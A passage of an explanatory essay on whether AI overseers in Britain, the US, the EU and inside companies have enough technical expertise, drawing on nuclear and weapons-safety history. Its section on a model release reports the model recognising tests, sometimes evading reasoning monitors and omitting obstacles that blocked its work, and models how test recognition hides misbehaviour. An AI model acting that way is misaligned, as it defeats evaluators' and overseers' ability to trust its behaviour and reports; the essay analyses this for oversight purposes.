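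The institute's directors have changed more often than its senior scientists. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, succeeded Oliver Ilott and served as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By the end of November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were signing letters as directors. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September and took a post advising the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had earlier led a governance team at OpenAI.

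People also move from government into lobbying. A letter published by UK Parliament records a Commons committee's concern that Matt Clifford, formerly the Prime Minister's AI adviser and still chair of a government research agency, had accepted a global lobbying role.

### The American centre loses two directors in three months

The American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". In autumn 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, now lists among the centre's duties guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.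 Defending American companies abroad can conflict with the centre's work testing their products for danger. The Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict when it both collected oil revenue and policed the wells.

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre. Officials replaced him with Chris Fall before he had finished the hiring process, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats a Washington Post report that officials replaced Burns because the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic, with which the administration has clashed.

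Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned after three months. Since July the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, has also been the centre's acting director. He was dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. The department therefore had a candidate with direct experience of building these models and gave the job to someone without it. If the Post is right, it did so because of the candidate's former employer. A ban on former employees of the leading companies would protect the centre from industry influence, but it would also exclude many of the people who know most about the models.

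The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If a specialist cost, say, $300,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computers.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted to attract them for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Short tours would bring in recent knowledge of how companies build models, but they would also mean frequent handovers. Staff who expect to return to a company might also hesitate to annoy it. The same worry applies to the power company employees on loan to Japan's nuclear regulator.

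A bill before Congress would make the centre permanent with $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the eventual figure should be closer to $100 million. The draft from the House Science Committee (2026) leaves the question of further powers for the centre to a possible study. For now the centre's access depends on voluntary agreements with the companies.

The White House has more influence than the centre. Companies apparently held back models from Britain at its request, and in June the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would transfer to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to the national cyber director, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited six months earlier to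 help manage the centre. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the centre more money and attention, and both effects are possible.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether anyone has softened a finding, because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain models. In August, members of Congress began asking why. In September, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration hasn't explained how it will check that they comply.

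### The European AI Office can demand access

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that sell general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties. Makers of the most advanced models have to notify the Commission, and assess and reduce serious risks.

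The Office's main powers, set out in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, are to demand documents, to evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and to require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office could therefore penalise a company that refused it access, whereas the British institute could not. Companies that put a model on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

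The Office has fewer specialists than the British institute. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 people there worked on AI safety. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The two targets cover slightly different groups of staff, but both are at least four times the reported 40. By August the Commission was hiring more, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

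The Office's workload also grew when an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the regulation made the Office solely responsible for many AI products whose maker also built the underlying model. The staff who evaluate the strongest models could easily end up spending their time on ordinary products.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office and can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model. The panel legally came into being in August 2025, but the Commission was still accepting applications that September, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025). Its 60 members began two-year terms in June 2026, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. As with Crawford's consultants, the Office's own staff still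 need to know what to ask the panel.

### Article 70 and the national authorities

National authorities supervise most other uses of AI in the EU, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 70 of the Act requires each government to name these authorities and give them adequate money, equipment and staff. Each authority must have enough staff "permanently available" whose expertise includes an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing. They must also know about cybersecurity, data protection, fundamental rights, health and safety, and the relevant standards and law.

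This is close to what Crawford wanted the Department of Energy to have. Because the staff must be permanently available, an authority can't be made up of lawyers who hire a consultant for each case. Governments must also review their authorities' needs every year, a little like the inventory of posts that the Safety Board requested in 1993. However, the Article doesn't define a sufficient number of staff or set any qualification or examination for them.

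Many governments missed the first deadline, 2 August 2025, for naming their authorities. Each government also had to report to the Commission by that date on its authorities' resources and whether they were adequate, and must do so again every two years. Governments therefore assess their own authorities, as the Department of Energy's supervisors assessed people they had hired. The Commission passes the reports to a board of national representatives, but Article 70 doesn't require anyone to publish them, so the public has no easy way to compare countries' expertise.

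Ireland, where several large American technology companies have their European headquarters, planned to open a new national AI office by August 2026, according to Foxxe Labs. Small countries will probably find the requirement hardest to meet. If each of the 27 members hired only five people with an in-depth understanding of AI, the total would be 135, almost as many as the AI Office's whole staff. They would all be recruiting from the same pool as the Office and the companies. Postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk uses gives governments more time to hire, but it also reduces the pressure to do so.

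### Who decides on a release

Inside a company, line management decides whether to release a model. Under the safety framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, a group of employees reviews the test results and advises the company's leaders, who decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision, which they had to share with the board and the company's trustees before going ahead.

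The people at the top of these companies generally know the technology, which brings the companies closer to Rickover's standard than the Department of Energy was in 1990. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, trained as a physicist and led research at OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, who became Anthropic's responsible scaling officer in 2024, was a physics professor whose work helped explain how models improve with size. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left university before finishing a computer science degree and spent much of his career as an investor, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is a computer scientist.

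They are also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with rivals, which makes oversight difficult. The Commons committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their own models meet them. Former employees told it about commercial pressure, and about contracts and financial penalties that discourage people from raising concerns. An overseer outside the company depends on people who raise concerns, as the Safety Board did when Walter Tamosaitis wrote to it about the mixers at Hanford.

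AI companies sometimes slow development despite commercial pressure. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The companies' managers decided when to stop and when to resume.

### OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust

A company's directors can oversee its managers. In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee independent of management, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests before a major release, and it can delay the release until they have addressed its concerns.

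The committee started with four members. Its chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and has published widely on how to attack and protect AI models. Adam D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Paul Nakasone is a retired general who led the National Security Agency, and Nicole Seligman was Sony's chief lawyer. The members had considerable experience in security, law and management, but only Kolter did research on AI. If he missed a flaw in a test, the others would have struggled to find it. A company can fix this cheaply by giving the committee its own technical staff, who could repeat some of the tests instead of reading about them.

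Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors, and the trustees may not directly hold the company's shares, according to Fortune's October 2026 article on Anthropic's filing to go public. The founders control a little over half the votes on almost everything else. The trust's power has no end date, but amendments could change it.

The trustees are more independent of the company's profits than its managers are, but they don't approve each release. They influence releases mainly by choosing board members who might object. They don't need to be able to read a test report themselves, but they do need to recognise which candidates for the board can. One of the first trustees, Paul Christiano, was a prominent researcher on how to keep AI systems under human control. He left in 2024 to work at the American government's AI safety institute, which suggests that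 such experts were scarce. Most of the other early trustees came from charities, health and public policy.

### Safety teams that lost their leaders

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Both men left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to products, and he soon joined Anthropic.

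In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that could match people at most work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left to do research outside the industry. In February 2026 the company closed its small Mission Alignment team, and that team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist.

A company can have sensible reasons for closing a safety team. Safety researchers who sit with the people training a model learn about problems earlier than a separate group would, and OpenAI has continued to publish safety tests. Keeping a separate team also guarantees little, as the history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's operating experience office suggests.

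When a company dissolves a safety team, the members can't easily take the team's authority and resources with them. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a leader senior enough to argue with the chief executive, and a promised share of computing power that other groups couldn't simply take over. Researchers scattered among product groups have to persuade their own managers each time they raise a concern, and they may stop keeping a common record of which concerns the company has answered. Leike continued the work at Anthropic, so the field kept some of the expertise, but Anthropic's staff can't delay an OpenAI release.

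### What a reviewer of GPT-6.2 Astra had to judge

When a company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document that describes the tests and their results. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to its announcement, the model scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such documents at length, quotes less favourable findings from the system card. The new model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

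A manager without technical training could reasonably conclude from equal scores that the new model was as safe as the old one. A specialist would ask what happens to the score when a model recognises a test. Suppose, for illustration, that a model always behaves well when it knows it is in a test, and misbehaves in a share *t* of the situations that it takes to be real. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

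*m* = *t* × (1 − *a*).

Suppose models misbehave only when they don't recognise that they are being tested. An old model that recognises half its tests and misbehaves in 2 per cent of them would misbehave 4 per cent of the time in real use. A new model that recognises three-quarters of its tests and gets the same score would misbehave 8 per cent of the time, twice as often. OpenAI's models may not behave this way, and nobody has shown that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves worse when it thinks nobody is checking. Reviewers need to find out whether the models behave differently in tests, perhaps by comparing test results with records of real use, and to know how reliable the signs of recognition are.

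The finding on monitors needs similar care. Testers sometimes tell a model to evade a monitor to measure whether it can. A model that evades one without being told to is a much more serious problem. A reviewer has to check how the testers set up each experiment and judge whether the monitors OpenAI uses in practice resemble the ones that failed.

OpenAI also reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A good reviewer would ask whether customers who use the model outside Codex get the same instructions. Reviewers of the fuel-pool change faced a similar question about whether a safeguard still applied.

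In principle, reviewers could avoid some of these problems by looking inside the model. Interpretability research studies the calculations within a model to find out what it is representing or planning. On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey published an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team has found it difficult to fully explain how a model works, and will concentrate on safety research that can be useful within 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into readable text, and tools that do this now underlie monitors in Anthropic's products. The team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

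That assessment came from people who build the tools, and a board member or an official would have struggled to reach it independently. When a tool describes a model's internal activity in fluent English, the description is persuasive even if it is inaccurate. Someone reviewing a release would need to know how often the tool misses a planted deception, and whether researchers trained it on cases like those in the test. Without a reliable instrument, a reviewer has to weigh several imperfect kinds of evidence against one another. This takes more expertise than reading a single gauge, and the drillers on the Deepwater Horizon misread even a simple pressure test.

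### Who would judge "sufficient safeguards"?

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods improve, but a company would have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before going past each one. For the first limit, they think the criteria should focus on monitorability, or how well people can watch what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

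OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people doesn't specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgment, so it matters a great deal who interprets them.

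Even measuring capability takes expertise. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Companies first cut the text into pieces called tokens, roughly words or parts of words. If *L* is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, and *N* is the number of tokens, then

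perplexity = e^(*L*/*N*).

A lower perplexity means better prediction. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with *L* = 2,600. One company cuts the passage into 1,300 tokens and gets a perplexity of e^2, or about 7.4. The other cuts it into 1,000 and gets e^2.6, or about 13.5. A regulator who compared the published figures would think the first model much stronger, although they are equal. Dividing *L* by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem, but a company could still improve its figure by training on text that resembles the test.

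Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A judge would need staff who can run the measurement themselves and access to the models.

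Monitorability is harder to judge than perplexity because somebody has to decide which monitors count, how hard the testers should try to defeat them and what failure rate is acceptable. The companies' own researchers are the best qualified to decide, but their employers want to proceed. Researchers from rival companies would have similar knowledge, but they have a reason to delay a competitor and perhaps a stronger reason to avoid strict precedents that would also bind their own companies.

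The British institute is the most plausible government judge because its staff have the expertise and it belongs to neither AI superpower. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December, set out four principles for next year's G20 talks, including independent checks on developers, and offered the institute's evaluators to companies and other countries. But the British government can lose access for 17 days, so it can't be sure of finishing a review. The EU AI Office has the access and could order changes, but it has only begun to build its staff. The American centre is closest to the companies, but it has no permanent director and, for now, no published findings.

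Amodei instead wants public agencies or licensed private testers to examine models by law, with the power to block training or release. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Altman has supported access for independent evaluators too, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Private testers could probably pay enough to hire specialists, and a licence could require proof of competence. Legislators would have to decide who pays the testers, since factory auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid them.

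A qualified judge might also have to give an unwelcome answer. At the end of November, the institute's directors told the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that there was no reliable evidence that existing methods were sufficient to oversee and control substantially more powerful systems (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026, as reported in UA.News, *British PM to create AI committee*). Under OpenAI's proposal, that lack of evidence should be enough to stop a company at the next limit, because the company has to show that its safeguards work. This burden of proof is safer than the one the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff apparently applied at Davis-Besse, but the proposal gives nobody the power to tell a company that it hasn't met it.

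## How far lessons from hazardous facilities apply to AI

The case for giving AI's overseers their own long-serving engineers rests on an analogy with the oversight of reactors, waste plants and offshore wells. An overseer who can't check a claim has to rely on whoever makes it, and AI companies know far more about their models than the officials and directors who oversee them. Those overseers therefore need to recruit and retain their own experts.

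The claim that overseers without their own expertise depend on the companies they oversee has the most support. Japan's nuclear regulator accepted the power companies' estimates of tsunami height because it had none of its own, and the Department of Energy adopted its contractor's theory about benzene at Savannah River. An overseer can reduce its dependence without learning the technology, for example by making a company pay for any harm or by paying a rival laboratory to repeat a test. But a company couldn't cover the harm from an accident large enough to bankrupt it, and someone still has to choose which test to repeat.

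AI companies know more than their overseers because they build the models, choose most of the tests and see how customers behave. But even their researchers can't fully explain how a model works. This resembles Savannah River, where the contractor knew more about the chemistry than the department did but still didn't know enough. In such cases, an overseer most needs someone who can tell how much the company doesn't know.

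The claims behind the conclusion show that overseers need access to expertise, but not that the experts must be employees or stay for years.

### Writers who have made the comparison

Naval officers Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez proposed a large, Rickover-like Navy AI organisation in War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, when the Pentagon was still setting up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. They wanted one officer with a technical background to run it and answer to the head of the Navy. Like Rickover, this officer would also draw authority from outside the service. The main purpose was to get AI weapons into use, but they also thought that accountable military staff should oversee the weapons, rather than the companies building them, and that operators should learn enough not to trust algorithms blindly.

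Their plan would put the same people in charge of promoting a technology and judging its safety. Naval Reactors worked that way, but the United States ended that arrangement for civilian reactors in 1974. Rickover also had enemies who would have used any accident against him, and a Navy office racing to field new weapons might not face the same pressure.

Charles Yang, a former AI adviser at the Department of Energy, drew a different lesson from Rickover's career. His *Rickover's Lessons* is about how the United States can rebuild its industry, and he values close supervision of contractors mainly because it gets things built.

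*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that none is a perfect analogue. International controls like those on nuclear technology may suit AI that could do broad harm, takes large resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. Looser arrangements like those for the internet may suit AI that poses little risk. The report's nuclear precedent is the effort to stop the spread of weapons, which differs from inspecting reactors.

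Vermeer also warned that governments find physical things much easier to control than information. Someone can copy a model's files, so an inspector posted at one building may miss a copy running in another. But training the strongest models still takes large numbers of specialised chips, so inspectors could start with those.

Other researchers study "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew management advice from them in *Managing the Unexpected*. One of their principles is that in a crisis, whoever knows most about the problem should make the decision, whatever their rank. Hospitals have tried to copy these organisations, and one group in Iowa reported that its rate of serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. Its own specialists decided which reports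 to investigate, so the true improvement may have been smaller.

These ideas only partly apply to AI research. Controllers and carrier crews repeat similar tasks and usually find out quickly when they make a mistake. People training a new model are doing something for the first time, and the model's faults may not show until customers use it. Deferring to whoever knows most is also risky if the person who knows most about making a model powerful has thought little about controlling it.

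### Expertise in an unsettled field

Rickover's staff could examine engineers on thermodynamics because its questions have established answers. There is no agreed method for showing that an AI model is safe, so it is reasonable to ask what a government expert on AI would need to know.

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, faced a similar problem in 1968. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons had crashed or broken up several times, and nobody knew well enough how a bomb's circuits behaved in a fire. A team under Stan Spray burned and crushed the parts to find out. They learned that a charred circuit board could start to conduct electricity, and that solder that had melted and broken a circuit could flow back and reconnect it.

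By 1972 Sandia's engineers had worked out principles for safer nuclear weapons. The arming signal should be unlike anything a fire or lightning could produce by chance. Barriers should keep stray current from the detonators, and in extreme heat a part essential to detonation should fail harmlessly before the barriers do. The engineers became experts by running tests that nobody had run before. AI overseers can do the same if they have access to the models.

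Regulators will learn less from testing AI models than from testing a circuit board, which behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is watching. Some models show signs of detecting when they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

### Experts who come from the companies

Most people who have trained one of the strongest models work for an AI company or recently left one. A regulator that hires them runs the same risk of capture as a nuclear regulator that hires reactor engineers from the industry.

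McLemore and Jimenez thought the Navy could train its own specialists and keep them with interesting problems, special pay and faster promotion. They conceded that these specialists would otherwise leave for industry. Their solution worked for reactors, but Rickover controlled the reactors on which his recruits trained. AI companies control access to their newest models, so a government needs their cooperation to train people on those models.

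Rickover also worried about his staff befriending contractors. According to Yang, he told an engineer he was sending to a contractor's site "not even to let your dogs get friendly with their dogs". That rule might work for someone with a career in government, but it would do little for a researcher on a two-year government tour from OpenAI, who already has friends at the company.

Universities are another source of experts, and they can keep people for decades without putting them on a company's payroll. But academics also need access to AI models. According to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* (2026), the cryptographer Chris Peikert has asked AI companies to give academics access to their strongest models and enough computing time to test them. He also wants companies to publish their failed attacks on cryptography, since these help researchers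 judge which cryptographic systems are strong.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

Rickover told Congress, "Complex jobs cannot be accomplished effectively with transients," but he was talking about reactors that ran for decades. Long service might seem less valuable in AI oversight, because a specialist who spent 2024 studying that year's models may know little about the ones companies release now.

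This depends on what the specialist has learned. If an official learns at a steady rate, and knowledge loses half its value every *h* years, then after *t* years the official has

1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)

of the most that anyone could accumulate. Techniques for testing models might lose half their value in a year. An official would then reach 75 per cent of the maximum after two years and gain little by staying longer. Knowledge of a company's past promises, and of which of its reassurances turned out to be wrong, might have a half-life of ten years. An official would have only 13 per cent of that after two years, but 50 per cent after ten.

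Short tours can therefore supply the technical knowledge that goes out of date fastest, as long as new people keep arriving. They are poorly suited to keeping track of unfixed problems. The useful thing to remember at Davis-Besse was that the filters had been clean three years earlier, and at Chernobyl it was a test result from 1983.

### Could a guard have stopped Chernobyl?

If overseers can't find enough experts, they might rely on outsiders willing to overrule the experts. *Could you have stopped Chernobyl?*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, asks readers to imagine that they are guarding the control room of the Soviet reactor that exploded on 26 April 1986. They hear technicians say that something is wrong with the reactor, while Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, insists on finishing a test. The post argues that the guard should remove Dyatlov, and that laymen in general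 should step in when an expert's leadership or advice poses an imminent threat.

A reader replied that the quarrel came from a television drama and recommended the 1992 report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the IAEA. In a passage quoted in *Part 6* of a blog about the accident, Dyatlov remembered a quiet control room with no conversation. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the instrument records also show a calm test.

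The advisory group put more weight on the reactor's design in 1992 than it had in 1986, when it relied on a Soviet account that blamed the operators. Operators shut the reactor down by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing section, with water beneath the graphite when the rod was fully raised. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed the water out and, because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, briefly raised the power at the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

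A Soviet commission, whose report the group reprinted, found that the instrument readings gave no reason to intervene before 01:23:40, when an engineer pressed the shutdown button. The commission thought that a shutdown at any time from about 00:30 might have damaged the core, but wanted further studies to confirm this. If a guard had come in at 01:00 and ordered a shutdown, the order might have caused the explosion.

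The operators had still made serious mistakes. The test plan called for a power of 700 megawatts, but they could reach only 200 and changed the plan on the spot. They had also raised so many rods that only the equivalent of about 8 remained in the core, when the minimum was 15. The computer that calculated this number was about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes to do so. An outsider with the test plan could have seen that the power was too low, but making the reactor safe again would have required an understanding of the rods that the operators lacked.

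The best time to step in was 1983, when engineers found the fault in the control rods at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania. *Reasons and scale of the accident*, on the Chernobyl plant's website, dates the finding to December and adds that tests on the reactor that later exploded had shown the same effect. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but made none. The advisory group judged that an independent technical review would surely have exposed the design faults. A competent regulator with a list of unanswered questions would have had a far better chance of preventing the accident than a brave guard.

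A layman has more to go on when experts object. Suppose that 1 test in 100 is dangerous, and that technicians object to 90 per cent of the dangerous tests and 10 per cent of the safe ones. After an objection, the chance of danger is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.083,

or about 1 in 12. Someone who knows no physics should then stop the test if a disaster would cost more than 12 times as much as the delay. If the technicians say nothing, as at Chernobyl, the chance is about 1 in 900.

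The writer's other example, the space shuttle Challenger, fits this better. The night before its launch in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Morton Thiokol urged NASA to postpone it because cold could stiffen the rubber seals in the rockets. The company's managers agreed at first, but under questioning from NASA they decided without the engineers to withdraw the advice. The launch went ahead, and all seven astronauts died.

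Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argued that preventing the accident would have meant acting on every warning that looked equally serious. The LessWrong writer replied that no other warning was as serious. They disagree about how often engineers raise false alarms. If technicians objected to half of all safe tests, there would be only about a 1 in 56 chance that a test they objected to was dangerous.

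The writer conceded that the port of Beirut was a better comparison for AI. Officials there exchanged letters for years about a warehouse of ammonium nitrate before it exploded in 2020, and there was no single moment at which to overrule anyone. Another reader objected that AI has no control room either, and that stirring up the public against researchers would only harden their views. The writer answered that some experts would never be persuaded.

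### Sixteen years to fix a known danger

A well-founded objection can take a long time to have an effect, as Sandia's engineers found. Bob Peurifoy became the laboratory's director of weapon development in 1973 and read the accident reports, including those on a bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961. According to the physicist Sidney Drell, only one switch, which stayed off, prevented one of the bomber's bombs from exploding with full force.

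Peurifoy required the new safety features in all new designs. In 1974 he and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission about their concerns with the older weapons and recommended improving or retiring many of them. Some managers at Sandia had argued that this would suggest the laboratory's earlier work was flawed. The armed forces resisted changes to weapons they already held. Spray showed burned circuit boards to officials for years, and a colleague estimated that more than 5,000 people from outside the laboratory had seen his briefing by 1990.

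The first bombs with the new features entered service in 1976, but many older weapons stayed on alert. In 1988 Gordon Moe led a federal review that strongly criticised the management of one of them, the SRAM-A missile. The following spring Peurifoy met for half an hour with Senator John Glenn, who was visiting Sandia, and Glenn went to the Secretary of Energy. After articles in the Washington Post, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert in June 1990, sixteen years after the letter.

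Peurifoy had the expertise, and he stayed long enough to have his evidence ready when a senator finally listened, but he lacked authority over weapons already in military hands. He and a colleague could refuse to sign the release of a new weapon until it had the safety features, and new weapons began to improve within a few years. Authority doesn't fully explain why older weapons improved more slowly, since changing a design is also cheaper than rebuilding a finished weapon. An AI regulator that could block new releases but not withdraw older models might run into the same problem.

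### Two weeks to assess an attack on encryption

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic gave several cryptographers results about lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. Lattice cryptography hides information in many-dimensional grids of points and should resist future quantum computers. The most striking result was a new quantum method for attacking some lattice problems. Anthropic published the work on 30 November, and the same day a panel of 21 researchers published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

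The panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the current American standards than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for the new attack to succeed. The panel expected the method to improve, but recommended continuing the move to the new standards at the highest security level each application can support. Three days later, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

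These cryptography researchers did not need to be government employees to be useful. They served in a personal capacity, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), though several had ties to cryptocurrency businesses. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that many had attended the same workshop at MIT in mid-November. In 2024, outside experts took only eight days to find the error in another researcher's claimed attack on lattices, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*.

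This is the best counterexample to the claim that overseers need experts on their own staff. But cryptographers had decades of published work behind them and a precise question about how much computation an attack would take. Whether a model will deceive its users is much harder to define. The panel also found no emergency, so nobody had to do anything expensive. Sandia's engineers also reached their technical conclusions fairly quickly, but they spent most of the sixteen years trying to get people to accept the cost.

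The arrangement also relied on Anthropic's willingness to share. On 2 December American officials announced that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, and said that these affect some cryptography now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. There may be good reasons to keep an attack secret until users can protect themselves, but in the meantime the public has no independent assessment to compare with the officials' judgement.

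### When AI supplies the expertise

The cryptographers used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the resources it would need. Overseers of any technology could use AI in similar ways. The inspectors at Davis-Besse had far more problem reports than they could follow up, but a model could read them all and flag the clogged filters. If AI can do this, a government might question whether it needs to compete with OpenAI for engineers.

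How far these lessons apply to AI depends partly on how easily people can check a model's work. A computer can verify each step of a formal mathematical proof, so it matters little whether a person or a machine wrote it. But a verified proof does not by itself establish the security implications that people attribute to it, as Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. Cryptographers still had to work out what Anthropic's theorem meant for real systems.

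Checking a result can also take longer than discovering it. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude took about a week to develop an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. According to Coin Insider, two researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence that it worked. This is only one case, and better tools may speed up the checking. But if companies' models produce safety arguments faster than people can examine them, overseers will need more experts.

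There is a further difficulty when the system under review is itself an AI. An overseer might use a model from the same company, or one trained on similar material, and the reviewer could share the faults it is supposed to find. Say that a human reviewer catches half of all dangerous faults. An AI reviewer catches 80 per cent of ordinary faults but none of those it shares with the system under review. If a share *s* of the faults are shared, the AI catches

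0.8 × (1 − *s*)

of the total, which is worse than the human whenever *s* is above 37.5 per cent. If half the faults are shared, the AI catches 40 per cent. Using both would catch 70 per cent, provided that the human's misses are unrelated to the AI's.

Nobody knows the value of *s* for today's models. Overseers can roughly estimate it by planting faults in a system and counting how many the AI reviewer misses, but the people planting the faults need to know the technology well enough to make them realistic.
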